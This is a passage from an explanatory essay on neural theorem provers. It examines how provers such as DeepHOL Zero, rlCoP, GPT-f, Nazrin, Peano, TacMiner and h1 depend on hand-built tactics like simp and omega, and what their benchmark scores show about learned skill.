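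| 4 | Apply the methods of a particular field | `continuity`, `measurability` |

A tactic may call tactics on lower levels but not on higher ones. Removing everything from level 2 upwards would therefore prevent a prover from running simp indirectly through another tactic. The rule is not perfect, since a user can tell simp to call omega for side conditions, but it would be a good starting point for an experiment on automation.

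The second way groups tactics by function into about 35 categories. The categories for Lean's own tactics follow the headings of Lean's reference manual, and those for Mathlib's tactics follow the folders of its source code.

The third is by the axioms that a tactic's proofs may use. The first of three tiers makes up 57% of the total and contains tactics that need no axioms beyond Lean's basic logic, such as `exact` and `decide`. Another 29%, including `simp`, `ring` and `omega`, may use one or both of two weak axioms, one about equivalent statements and the other about grouping objects into classes. The remaining 14% can use the axiom of choice, which implies that every statement is either true or false. These include `by_contra`, which starts a proof by contradiction. Fan and DeDeo first classified the tactics with tests written by a language model, then ran each tactic on six small theorems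 and moved it to a stronger tier if its proofs used more axioms than expected. Six theorems may not reveal everything a complicated tactic can do.

For their experiment, they had Meno prove three theorems from Terence Tao's *Analysis I* many times. A list of permitted lemmas kept it from simply citing Mathlib's versions. In one condition it had every tactic, and in the other it lost those that use the axiom of choice:

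| Theorem | Proofs with every tactic | Proofs without choice |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's paradox | 36 | 29 |
| A set has fewer elements than it has subsets | 36 | 31 |
| The real numbers are complete | 25 | 26 |

To measure how similar two proofs were, they ran each proof through Goedel-Prover-V2-32B and recorded the state of one of its middle layers at the last token, a list of 5,140 numbers. They compared these lists instead of the full proof terms, which were impractical to compare because a few dozen words of Lean can expand into many hundreds of connected parts. They used the distances between lists to draw a two-dimensional map of each theorem's proofs. Distances on the maps matched the original ones closely, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97.

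Proofs from the two conditions often lay close together. Fan and DeDeo suggest that Meno's usual proofs often avoided the axiom of choice anyway, so Meno had little to change. Tao's Lean proofs lay far from all of Meno's. However, there was only one human proof for each theorem, and the distance may reflect coding style as much as mathematical strategy.

Meno shows how to withhold tactics, but its results are weak evidence of how much provers depend on automation. The experiment removed tactics for one kind of logical reasoning and left the other 86% available, including simp and omega. Fan and DeDeo report how many proofs they analysed but not what share of attempts succeeded, so the restriction's effect on the success rate is unknown. They also did not retrain the language model, which would have been necessary to distinguish tactics it needs from those it uses out of habit. They consider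 a complete ban on any strategy "likely impossible" and aimed only to make some strategies harder to use.

### The nearest tests of automation

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have removed the automation tactics from a prover trained by reinforcement learning, either during training or only during testing. Ji and colleagues changed the reward for using automation but left all the tactics available. Xie and colleagues tested provers on steps that no single tactic on their list could prove, but they also left the provers' tactics available.

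Viennot and colleagues came closer by accident. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose language model, on 244 miniF2F problems in Rocq, with two attempts at each. Rocq's arithmetic tactics, such as lia and lra, need an import, which the rules against cheating did not allow. When Viennot and colleagues loaded the tactics in advance, the results changed as follows:

| Difficulty | Attempts | New successes | New failures | Net gain |
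|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 260 | 66 | 2 | 25 points |
| Medium | 158 | 29 | 3 | 16 points |
| Hard | 70 | 4 | 0 | 6 points |
| All | 488 | 99 | 5 | 19 points |

This resembles an ablation at test time only, since the model stayed the same. But before the change, the checker could reject a correct proof just because it contained the forbidden import, so part of the gain may have nothing to do with what the tactics can do. Haiku may also have wasted attempts on tactics it was used to having, so the 19 points, like the 40 in the invented example, may reflect both its habit of using the tactics and its need for them.

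The gain was smallest on hard problems. In a separate test, Viennot and colleagues ran a fixed list of Rocq's automatic tactics without any model and solved 35% of the easy problems, 6% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. Both results suggest that the tactics contribute most on problems that need little preparation.

*ProofAug* (2025) did the reverse and added automation to an existing prover. When a proof fails, the procedure keeps the proof's overall structure and tries to fill in the faulty parts with automation, falling back on a coarser outline if necessary. With one attempt per problem, this raised the miniF2F score of a small version of Kimina-Prover from 44.3% to 50.4%. The prover could already write Lean's automation tactics, so some of the gain probably came from calling them in places where it had not.

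## Provers without human proofs or without high-level tactics

Nobody appears to have published the full two-by-two comparison, but researchers have built several provers without human proofs or without strong tactics, and each covers part of that comparison. Most date from 2018 to 2022. Newer provers such as AlphaProof solve far more problems, but they have both human proofs and strong tactics.

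### Human tactics without human proofs

In *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation*, Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues (2019) trained a prover, known as DeepHOL Zero, without human proofs. It works in HOL Light and kept that system's tactics, including a rewriting tactic, ARITH_TAC for arithmetic, and MESON, which searches for a proof in first-order logic. It also kept the library's theorem statements in their original order. To prove a theorem, it could use any earlier theorem as a lemma, even one it had not proved itself.

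At each step, a neural network scores the tactics and about 10,000 earlier theorems. There are few tactics, so a random choice is sometimes right, but an untrained network almost never picks a useful theorem and so finds hardly any proofs to learn from. The first version without human proofs got stuck for this reason and solved only 7.0% of 3,225 validation theorems.

Bansal and colleagues worked around this with a formula from document search. Each symbol has the weight log(N/n), where N is the number of theorems in the library and n is the number that contain the symbol. If 9,000 out of 10,000 theorems contain "=", its weight is about 0.1, while a symbol found in only 10 has a weight of about 6.9. Theorems that share rare symbols with the goal therefore rank highest. The prover combines theorems selected by this formula with the network's choices and passes up to 32 of them to a tactic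 at once. If the step helps to complete a proof, a program removes the theorems one at a time, keeps those whose removal changes the result, and trains the network to prefer them.

| Training | Final model | Solved at any point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Human proofs only | 49.95% | |
| Human proofs and its own | 59.9% | 69.1% |
| Its own proofs, with the formula | 56.3% | 64.1% |
| Its own proofs, without the formula | 7.0% | 7.3% |

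Without human proofs, the final model solved 3.6 percentage points fewer theorems, or about 116. It still beat the model that only imitated people.

The tactics made this kind of learning possible. Bansal and colleagues took successful steps from human proofs and added unrelated theorems. Within a one-second limit, MESON still succeeded 87% of the time with eight extra theorems and 53% of the time with 16. Rewriting was more tolerant, giving the same result 86% of the time with 16 extra theorems. The prover could therefore guess a long list of theorems and leave the tactic to find the few that mattered. If each tactic had accepted only one theorem, far fewer guesses would have worked. MESON's search therefore helped produce the training data as well as the proofs.

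The formula also accounted for much of the prover's success. When the formula chose all the theorems and the network chose only the tactics, the prover solved 43% at some point in training, compared with 64.1% when the network also helped choose theorems. Random tactics combined with the formula proved about 20% of the training theorems.

*TacticZero* (Wu, Walder and colleagues, 2021) is a prover for HOL4 trained without human proofs or a formula for choosing lemmas. It had nine tactics to choose from, although the paper's title describes it as learning "from scratch". Three of these tactics, simp, fs and rw, run HOL4's simplifier, and metis_tac searches for first-order proofs. The others do induction, split goals or apply a single theorem. TacticZero learned which tactic to use, which lemmas to pass to it, and when to abandon a line of attack and return to an earlier one.

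With 10 seconds per problem, the results on 268 test theorems were:

| Method | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| TacticZero | 132 |
| E, Vampire and Z3 combined, with learned lemma selection | 112 |
| E | 68 |
| Vampire | 47 |
| Z3 | 41 |
| metis_tac alone, with no lemmas | 13 |

E, Vampire and Z3 are external provers that HOL4 can call. In the last three of their four rows, each prover received every available lemma.

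A single call to metis_tac solved only 5% of the problems, so TacticZero's 49% did not come simply from calling its strongest search tactic. But Wu and colleagues had chosen the theorems because they were known to be provable with the nine tactics, and the external provers had no such guarantee. TacticZero proved 71 theorems that the external provers did not, and they proved 51 that it missed. Some of the 71 may be explained by TacticZero's ability to use induction, which provers of this kind do not normally attempt.

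One of its proofs concerns two lists whose elements match in pairs under some relation. The theorem is that the lists still match after the first n elements of each are dropped. The human proof considers whether n is longer than the list and cites several lemmas about cutting and joining lists. TacticZero uses induction on n, then on the first list, and calls fs to finish every case:

```
Induct_on 'n'
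  first case:   strip_tac, then fs[]
  second case:  Induct_on 'l1', then fs[] in each case
```

TacticZero followed much the same pattern as Boyer and Moore's prover, with induction followed by simplification. TacticZero discovered which variables to induct on, and the simplifier supplied the facts about lists.

Part of the prover's score also came from learning where to search. When Wu and colleagues kept its learned choices of tactics and lemmas but replaced its learned backtracking with fixed search strategies, the best breadth-first search proved 116 theorems and the best depth-first search 96.

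Later and much larger provers, such as AlphaProof, mostly kept human proofs in their training.

### Learning over elementary steps

*Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues, 2018) presented rlCoP, an earlier prover for first-order logic that used neither human proofs nor strong tactics. Like a resolution prover, rlCoP assumes the goal is false. It then builds a tree of statements and tries to reach a contradiction on every branch.

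The connection calculus has only two kinds of step. An extension adds a clause with one part that contradicts the last statement on a branch, and opens a new branch for each of the clause's other parts. A reduction closes a branch whose last statement contradicts an earlier one. In the example from the section on early provers, the branch starts with "12 is not even". An extension with the clause "12 is not a multiple of 4, or 12 is even" opens a branch ending in "12 is not a multiple of 4". A second extension, with the assumption that 12 is a multiple of 4, closes that branch.

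Many clauses usually fit, so the difficulty is choosing between them. rlCoP runs thousands of trial searches and picks the step with the highest value of

w/n + 2p·√(ln N / n).

Here n is the number of times the search has tried the step, w is the total reward from those attempts, N is the number of visits to the current position, and p is an estimate of how promising the step is. The first term favours steps that have worked well, while the second favours promising steps that the search has rarely tried. Before any training, p is the same for every step, and the reward for an unfinished proof with k open goals is 0.95ᵏ. Training replaces both with estimates learned from rlCoP's own searches.

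For comparison, Kaliszyk and colleagues used mlCoP, a prover that takes the same kinds of step but follows a search order designed by people, trying shorter proofs before longer ones. Each prover could make 200,000 inferences per problem:

| Prover | 2,003 problems also used for training | 3,252 unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| Random steps | 434 | 431 |
| mlCoP | 876 | 1,143 |
| rlCoP before training | 770 | 804 |
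| rlCoP after training | 1,235 | 1,624 |

With 20 times as many inferences as the trained rlCoP, mlCoP solved 1,034 of the 2,003 problems, and rlCoP still solved 19.4% more. Since rlCoP had trained on those problems, its results on unseen ones are better evidence. It solved 42% more of these than mlCoP did with the same number of inferences. Counting inferences somewhat overstates rlCoP's advantage, because its learned estimates slow it to about a quarter of mlCoP's speed. In the first comparison, however, rlCoP's 200,000 inferences take about 12 seconds at the average speeds that Kaliszyk and colleagues measured, while mlCoP's 4 million take about a minute.

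The most useful comparison for the question of inherited skill is between rlCoP before and after training. Training doubles the number of unseen problems it solves, from 804 to 1,624. The permitted steps are the same in both cases, so no simplifier or arithmetic tactic can explain the gain.

People still supplied some guidance by designing the features rlCoP learns from, such as the number and size of the open goals, and by tuning its settings by experiment. Other automated provers had already solved all of the problems. Each problem also came with its own axioms, so rlCoP did not have to find useful lemmas in a large library, which was the main obstacle for DeepHOL Zero.

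### Human proofs without strong tactics

Metamath is a proof assistant with a single rule. A step cites an earlier theorem and says what to substitute for its variables. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, explain this with the fact that 3 + 2 = 5:

```
goal:       3 + 2 = 5
theorem:    if A = B and B = C, then A = C
substitute: A is 3 + 2,  B is 4 + 1,  C is 5
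new goals:  3 + 2 = 4 + 1   and   4 + 1 = 5
```

The second new goal is the definition of 5, and the first needs further steps. In Lean, `norm_num` would prove the whole statement in one call, but a prover in Metamath has to come up with 4 + 1. Polu and Sutskever estimate that formal proofs are 10 to 20 times as long as the informal originals in Metamath, compared with one to three times in Lean, HOL Light or Rocq.

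The prover GPT-f is a language model trained on human proofs from Metamath's main library. With 32 searches per theorem, it proved 56.22% of the test theorems, while the best earlier system had proved 21.16%. It also found 23 proofs shorter than the human versions, and Metamath's maintainers added them to the library.

Most of this skill came from human material. In tests with a smaller search budget, a model trained only on the formal proofs and some generated ones solved 31.6% of the validation theorems. Pretraining on web text, mathematical papers and code raised this to 42.6%, and two rounds of training on the model's own searches raised it to 47.2%.

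GPT-f also had to learn what a tactic such as `ring` would have done for it. Polu and Sutskever wrote programs that generate Metamath proofs about arithmetic and algebra. The arithmetic program follows the ordinary school methods for addition and multiplication. Adding two nine-digit numbers takes an average of 48 steps, and dividing 18-digit numbers takes 292. They added 400 of these generated proofs to the training data, where they made up about 1% of the total. The larger model then improved as follows on new problems of the same kinds:

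| Problems | Without the generated proofs | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-digit addition | 12% | 76% |
| Nine-digit division | 5% | 32% |
| Algebraic identities | 7% | 82% |

GPT-f had no tactic for arithmetic, but it learned to imitate a method that people had programmed, so the human strategy that a tactic would encode reached it through its training examples. Unlike a user of `norm_num`, GPT-f had to generalize from 100 examples of addition to other numbers.

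### One training method in three systems

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* describes Evariste, a prover that trained in Metamath and Lean. Its search selects a whole partial proof at a time because every goal a tactic leaves must be proved. If a tactic leaves two goals and the network estimates their chances of being proved at 50% and 40%, the tactic gets a value of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. In aesop, by contrast, each of the two goals would keep the full priority of the rule that produced them.

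Evariste first trained on example proofs and then continued training on its own. It also trained in Equations, a small system built for the project, whose steps are simple rules such as A + B = B + A. Equations has no library of human proofs, so the first stage there used randomly generated theorems.

| System | Test | Examples only | After training on its own proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath | Unseen library theorems, 32 attempts | 61.2% | 72.4% |
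| Lean | miniF2F test problems, 64 attempts | 35.3% | 41.0% |
| Equations | 160 identities, solved at least once in training | at most 36% | 91.3% |

The gains in Metamath and Equations are good evidence that a prover can learn from its own searches without a simplifier or an arithmetic solver. Evariste's proof of an identity for tan(3x) in Equations has 117 steps. The generated theorems were much simpler than the identities, so Evariste could not have learned such proofs just by copying. Extra attempts don't explain the gain either, because a model that stayed fixed after the first stage never exceeded 36% with a similar number of attempts.

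The rows for Metamath and Lean do not show whether strong tactics help, because the problems and the training data also differ. One set of problems comes from a library and the other mostly from competitions and courses. Metamath supplied about a million proof steps from 35,000 theorems, or 29 per theorem, while Lean supplied 144,000 steps from 24,000 theorems, or six per theorem. Human proofs in Metamath spell out the small steps that a Lean user leaves to simp or linarith. A Metamath prover therefore gets less help from tactics but is trained on far more human reasoning.

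In Metamath and Equations, Evariste learned from the proofs with the fewest steps, but in Lean it learned from those whose tactics took the least computing time. This would discourage a slow call to nlinarith, even one that replaced several lines.

Its Lean score is now far out of date, but later provers such as Pythagoras-Prover could also use Lean's tactics, so their progress is weak evidence of how well a prover could do without them.

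### Atomic tactics in Lean

*Nazrin* (Aniva, Oikawa and colleagues, 2026), a more recent prover, works in Lean without its usual automation. It replaces Lean's open-ended set of tactics with a short list of "atomic tactics", each of which offers only a finite number of choices on any goal. The full list is meant to be enough to prove every provable statement. The tactic `apply` is atomic because it takes one lemma and Lean has a finite number of lemmas to choose from, but `simp` is not, because a user can pass it a list of lemmas of any length.

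Each rewrite applies one lemma at one place, and Nazrin's network has to choose the lemma, the part of the goal to change, and the direction of the equation. Simp normally makes all three choices automatically, using lemmas whose direction people chose in advance.

Nazrin retains some automation. Its tactics include `decide`, which can carry out a long yes-or-no computation in one step, and `contradiction`, which looks for conflicting hypotheses. Before querying the network, Nazrin automatically tries `intro`, which introduces variables and hypotheses, and the tactics that can close a goal. But it has no simplifier, linear arithmetic solver or general proof search.

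Nazrin's network is tiny by current standards. The version for Mathlib has 11 million parameters, and it can run on an ordinary computer without a graphics card. Aniva and colleagues sorted the theorems so that each came after those it depended on, then divided them into slices of about 10,000. They trained on one slice and tested on the next, allowing 15 seconds per theorem. Nazrin proved 57% of a sample from Lean's standard library and 34% of one from Mathlib. It proved some theorems that aesop could not, and some that grind could not.

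In these tests, Nazrin and aesop received exactly the lemmas they needed (perfect premise selection), which removes the problem that kept the first version of DeepHOL Zero at 7%. Grind had no such help, and Aniva and colleagues say this puts Nazrin at a disadvantage against it, though they appear to have meant an advantage. The test slices also seem to contain only theorems for which they had already found a proof in atomic tactics. Scores would probably be lower on a random sample of Mathlib theorems if the provers had to search the whole library for lemmas.

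### Whether simp's choices return

Nazrin's training proofs came from people. Aniva and colleagues wrote a program to break finished proof terms into atomic steps, and it succeeded for about 58% of 170,180 theorems. Because the program starts from the finished term, it can break down a proof even if the original author wrote only `by simp`.

Suppose that the theorem is 0 + 1 * n = n and its human proof is a single call to simp. The proof term records the facts that simp used:

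```
1 * n = n
0 + n = n
```

Unrolling a simp call turns its rewrites into separate steps that cite one lemma each. A network trained on these steps can learn to remove a multiplication by 1 and then an addition of 0 without ever seeing the word "simp". Someone tagged both lemmas for the simp set and chose to have them rewrite from left to right, and simp's rule of working from the inside out determined their order, so the training data can reflect all three decisions.

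Nazrin does more than replay such steps, because it has to predict when they will help prove unseen theorems. It can also use a lemma in the opposite direction, which simp would not do by itself.

How much Nazrin owes to the simp set is unknown. Aniva and colleagues do not give separate success rates for proofs that used simp, omega or other automation. They stopped unrolling proofs at 3,000 steps, which may have excluded the longest machine-generated ones. Some of simp's steps hold by definition and leave no lemma in the proof term. A simple check would count how many rewrites in Nazrin's successful proofs use lemmas from the simp set, and how often those lemmas are applied in simp's direction. A stronger test would train a second network on the same number of examples, taken only from theorems whose original proofs avoided simp.

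### Comparing the scores

Four of these provers solved about half of their test problems, but this is a coincidence:

| Prover | Test problems | Solved | Reported computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHOL Zero | Theorems from HOL Light's library | 56.3% | Over 25 processor-years for one training run |
| TacticZero | HOL4 theorems with known proofs in nine tactics | 49.3% | Two weeks of training on one graphics processor |
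| rlCoP | Problems already solved by other automated provers | 49.9% | 200,000 inferences per problem |
| GPT-f | Theorems from Metamath's library | 56.2% | 32 searches per theorem |
| Nazrin | Mathlib theorems, with the right lemmas supplied | 34% | 15 seconds per theorem |

The test problems differ in difficulty, and two of the sets include only problems that somebody had already solved with similar or stronger methods. The logics differ too. A HOL4 prover can apply induction in one step with a tactic, whereas rlCoP has no such step and would need a suitable induction axiom among its assumptions. Libraries also divide their material differently, so a fact that is one lemma in HOL Light may be a long proof in Metamath. Computing budgets range from an ordinary computer to about 2,000 processors, and some figures cover training while others cover only the test.

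Comparisons within a single system are more reliable. DeepHOL Zero lost only 3.6 points without human proofs, but it still had the tactics, and it could learn only because they tolerate bad guesses. rlCoP doubled its score using elementary steps, and Evariste gained 11 points in Metamath. These results show that trained provers can learn more than which powerful tactic to call. They do not show that strong tactics are unnecessary, because none of the experiments compared the same prover with and without such tactics.

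These provers also relied on human strategy in other forms. GPT-f learned arithmetic from programmed examples, and Nazrin learned from proofs that simp may have helped to write. DeepHOL Zero used a formula for relevance, and even rlCoP began with a rule of thumb about open goals. Of these provers, rlCoP and the Equations version of Evariste came closest to doing without both human proofs and strong tactics, but both worked on much narrower problems than those in Mathlib.

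## Whether machines can find tactics of their own

The provers in the previous section learned to choose among steps that people had fixed in advance. A more advanced prover would also find sequences of steps that recur in its proofs and turn them into new tactics, so the strategy in those tactics would be learned instead of written by people.

### Tactics from a prover's own solutions

*Peano* (Poesia and Goodman, 2022) presents such a prover for beginners' algebra. Its problems come from five sections of the Khan Academy curriculum and range from evaluating 10 * (5 − 2) to solving 3x − 1 = 2. The prover starts with axioms such as a + b = b + a and a + 0 = a, and a built-in step for arithmetic with known numbers. A neural network learns which step to prefer by training on successful searches rather than human solutions.

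With the axioms alone, the prover learned to solve everything in the first two sections, where solutions take up to six steps, but it stalled on the third, where they take up to nine. A random search would find the shortest solution of x + 1 = 2 about once in a trillion attempts, so the prover found almost no solutions to learn from. The first version of DeepHOL Zero stalled for much the same reason.

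Poesia and Goodman then added a program that builds tactics from the prover's solutions. After each batch of problems, it takes every run of two or more consecutive steps and compares it with other runs of the same length. If two runs use the same axioms in the same order, the program keeps what they share and puts parameters where they differ:

```
first solution:    use a + 0 = a on x + 0,    then rewrite "answer = x + 0"
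second solution:   use a + 0 = a on 3x + 0,   then rewrite "3x + 0 = 6"
tactic(p, q):      use a + 0 = a on p,        then rewrite q
```

The program gives each candidate the score

m(n − 1)/p,

where n is the number of steps in the tactic, m is the number of places where it fits, and p is the number of parameters. Replacing n steps with one saves n − 1, so the top of the fraction counts the steps saved. Dividing by p penalises tactics that leave a lot to fill in. If the tactic above fits 40 places, it scores 40 × 1/2 = 20. A four-step tactic with two parameters that fits ten places scores 15. Candidates above a threshold join the prover's list of permitted steps. The program also rewrites the earlier solutions to use them, so that later tactics can contain earlier ones.

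With this addition, the prover eventually solved all the problems. Once it had 18 tactics, it could solve a simple equation in three steps, by adding a number to both sides and then simplifying each side. A random search would find this solution about once in 800,000 attempts, more than a million times as often as it would find the same solution written in axioms. Later the prover acquired a single tactic for the whole procedure and used it on harder equations.

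Poesia and Goodman also used the tactics to order the problems, placing each one after those whose tactics it built on. This order was much closer to Khan Academy's than a random order was. A second prover, trained on problems in this order, learned faster than the first.

These tactics are good examples of discovered skill because nobody wrote them, though people did write the axioms, in a form that already contains some strategy. The axiom for adding zero applies only to a sum a + 0 that is already in the solution, so the prover can remove zeros but never wastes time introducing them. Simp's rule for n + 0 works in the same direction. The learned tactics are much simpler than simp, because each is a short, fixed list of steps. They can't express "evaluate every operation you can", which requires repetition and a test for when to stop.

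### Tactics from human proofs

*Automated Discovery of Tactic Libraries for Interactive Theorem Proving* (Xin, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents TacMiner, which extracts tactics from human-written Rocq proofs. Peano's method compares consecutive steps, so it misses a pattern when an unrelated step comes in the middle, as in the following proof, adapted from one of the paper's examples. The hypotheses are `f`, that A implies D; `g`, that B implies C; and `h`, that A or B holds. The goal is "C or D".

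```coq
destruct h as [a | b].
- apply f in a. right. exact a.
- apply g in b. left. exact b.
```

The first line splits the proof into two cases. In the first case, the hypothesis `a` is that A holds, and `apply` uses `f` to turn this into D. Then `right` chooses the right-hand side of the goal, and `exact` proves it with `a`. The second case does the same with B and C. Both cases use `apply` and then `exact`, with another tactic in between.

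TacMiner first turns each proof into a graph. Each tactic call is a point, and an arrow runs from a call that produces a goal or hypothesis to any call that uses it. Here `exact` uses the hypothesis from `apply` and the goal from `right`, so it has an arrow from each. Neither `apply` nor `right` uses the other's result, so they have no arrow between them and could run in either order. Two proofs therefore have the same graph if they differ only in the order of independent steps or in the names of their hypotheses.

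TacMiner then searches for pieces that occur more than once. It starts from single tactics and extends them one connection at a time, trying only connections that occur in the proofs and dropping any piece that occurs only once. In the example, it finds `apply` followed by `exact` in both cases.

TacMiner rejects some recurring pieces because they can't become tactics. If `apply` uses the result of `intro`, and `exact` uses the result of `apply`, then a tactic can't consist of `intro` and `exact` alone, because `apply` would have to run between them.

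It scores the others by multiplying the number of places where a piece occurs by one less than its number of steps, and keeps the best. To avoid examining every possibility, it calculates the most that any extension of a piece could save, and abandons the piece if this is no better than the best score so far. It then replaces each occurrence of the winner with a call to a new tactic:

```coq
Ltac newTac p q := apply p in q; exact q.
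```

The two cases of the proof become:

```coq
- right. newTac f a.
- left. newTac g b.
```

TacMiner repeats the whole process on the shortened proofs until it finds no more tactics.

The proofs come from a Rocq textbook, the verified C compiler CompCert, a library for very large numbers, and several program verification projects. Xin and colleagues report 918 proofs, although their counts by topic add up to 819. They extracted tactics from 65% of the proofs and used them to rewrite the rest, which became 26% shorter. Their Rocq version of Peano's method shortened them by 9%. Some patterns therefore carry over to new proofs on the same topic.

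However, many of the tactics TacMiner found are closer to abbreviations than to general strategies. It extracted about 900 tactics from the full collection of proofs, and they fit 2,430 places in those proofs, an average of fewer than three each.

### The test with Copra

Xin and colleagues also tested whether the tactics help a prover. They used Copra, which gets its proof steps from a general-purpose language model, in this case GPT-4o. They did not retrain the model. Instead, they added the definition of each new tactic to its prompt, with one example of a proof state where the tactic applied. The results on 50 theorems were:

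| Tactics available to Copra | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Built-in tactics | 11 (22%) |
| Built-in tactics and those from Peano's method | 18 (36%) |
| Built-in tactics and those from TacMiner | 30 (60%) |

The choice of theorems favours TacMiner. Xin and colleagues picked theorems on which Copra had made some progress without finishing, and whose human proofs, once rewritten, used at least one of TacMiner's tactics. The gain would probably be smaller on a random sample, where many theorems would have no suitable tactic. The second condition also makes the comparison with Peano's method less fair, since the proofs did not have to use a tactic found by that method.

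A more serious concern is that the tactics may contain parts of the answers. Xin and colleagues kept the test proofs separate from those they used to extract tactics when they measured how much the proofs shrank, but they don't mention doing so for the Copra test. If they extracted tactics from the human proofs of the 50 theorems, a tactic could include several steps from the proof Copra was looking for. A useful control would give Copra the same fragments of human proof as plain examples instead of tactics. If it then proved nearly 30 theorems, most of the gain would come from seeing the human steps.

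TacMiner finds which steps belong together and which details vary between uses, but the people who wrote the proofs chose the steps and decided when to use them. In this sense, TacMiner compresses human strategy, whereas Peano's prover built its tactics from solutions it had found itself. The comparison in the table doesn't test this difference, because Peano's method also worked on human proofs there.

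TacMiner also cannot learn a tactic that inspects the goal before choosing what to do, because the graph records the steps an author took but not how the author chose them. The new tactics can still contain existing automation. One from CompCert splits a value into two cases, unfolds a definition in the first, and calls Rocq's search tactic `auto` in the second.

### Learned lemmas and learning inside grind

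Provers can also reuse facts. Xin and colleagues describe earlier programs that extracted lemmas from the libraries of Metamath and the proof assistant Mizar, and a more recent system in which a language model proposes lemmas to a Lean prover. A lemma is often better to keep than a tactic. Poesia and Goodman point out that if a tactic proves the same kind of fact about one number after another, there may be a general theorem that would make the tactic unnecessary.

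*Learned Interventions in Lean 4 grind* (2026) instead puts machine learning inside an existing tactic. The tactic keeps the algorithms people chose, and only some of its decisions can be learned. Song and colleagues similarly let a language model suggest rules during aesop's search.

### h1 and the bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, argues that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built around human knowledge. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument against hand-designed workflows for theorem proving, in which programmers specify how a language model should plan a proof, divide it into lemmas and share them among several agents.

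Their alternative, h1, is a simple loop in which a language model edits a Lean file and Lean returns errors and open goals after every edit. The model can also search Mathlib and test proof fragments. When it submits the file, a separate program checks the proof against the original statement. If the check fails, a language model summarises what the attempt achieved, and work continues from the same file until a proof passes or the money runs out. Helper lemmas in the file remain available throughout the run.

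Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with three workflows, each time using the same language model on both sides:

| Problems | Workflow | h1 |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, 672 competition problems | Goedel-Architect, four attempts: 597 solved, $1.47 per problem | 598 solved, $1.08 per problem |
| Five open problems posed by Paul Erdős | AlphaProof Nexus: 76% of attempts, $317 per success | 82.5% of attempts, $121 per success |
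| FormalQualBench, 23 graduate-level theorems | MerLean: 10 solved, $118 per success | 9 solved, $44 per success |

The second row leaves out a sixth Erdős problem, which AlphaProof Nexus solved and h1 did not solve in 16 attempts. Even so, the results are good evidence that much of the workflows' advantage over simpler systems came from stronger models or larger budgets. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 also settled eight of 236 problems listed as open.

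None of this shows that provers can do without hand-built tactics, because h1 leaves Lean, Mathlib and all their automation in place. Its prompt includes a worked example in which the model tries to prove n + 0 = n with `simp`, then by induction, and finally with `omega` alone.

Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that people designed h1's interface, and their tests show that it affects h1's results. With Gemini 3 Flash, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems with all its tools but only 49 without the tools for searching the library, testing fragments and inspecting goals. The prompt also contains human strategy, since it advises the model to break a complex proof into lemmas and sketch the structure first. On the six Erdős problems, one attempt with the detailed prompt did better than six with a one-line prompt, but the detailed prompt also told the model not to give up, which may explain much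 of the difference.

### Whether inherited strategy counts as skill

One position is that tactics are tools, like calculators, and that the skill is in using them well. Mathematicians inherit most of their methods too, and nobody discounts a proof because its author learned to complete the square at school. On this view, AlphaProof deserves full credit for its Olympiad proof, since nlinarith would have failed without the right inequality and hints. Some training methods treat tactics similarly. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) counts every tactic that Lean accepts as a verified reasoning step, even if it doesn't help to complete the proof, so a call to nlinarith is one step however much searching it does.

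The best objection to comparing tactics with calculators is that a tactic sometimes solves the whole problem, while a calculator rarely answers a whole exam question. Grind alone proved about a third of the problems in miniF2F, and solving one of those by calling grind is very little evidence of a prover's ability. The comparison is fair when the prover had to prepare the goal or find a hint. Skill with a tactic may also be of little use in a subject that has no such tactic, so a high score in algebra is weak evidence of ability in combinatorics.

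Others think hand-built strategy is a temporary aid that general learning will surpass. The h1 results support this for workflows, and Peano shows on a small scale that a prover can build some of its own tactics. Aniva and colleagues trained Nazrin to work without a simplifier or an arithmetic solver, though the training data were human proofs.

But the bitter lesson doesn't clearly apply to all tactics. It favours general methods that use computing power, and linarith's simplex algorithm is one. The simp set, with its thousands of hand-picked lemmas, looks more vulnerable. A language model that could write out an integer argument in full might still call omega, because running omega usually takes less computation than generating a page of text. One could test the prediction by running h1 with and without automation tactics on several generations of models. If the gap between the two scores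 shrank as the models improved, learning would be overtaking the tactics.

A third position is that researchers should measure the combination of prover and tactics, because that is what people use. An engineer who needs a proof that a program is correct doesn't care whether the network or omega found it. Dividing the credit may also be artificial when neither part would succeed alone, as with nlinarith and its hints.

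Nobody can tell from a combined score which part to improve, or what will happen when one of them changes. In the h1 experiments, for example, with the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a limit of $20 per problem, another simple loop called AxProverBase solved 18 of the 100 Putnam problems on which h1 solved 69. Somebody who saw only AxProverBase's score might have blamed the model. Moalla and colleagues could trace the gap to the design of the loop only because they kept the model fixed and changed what surrounded it.
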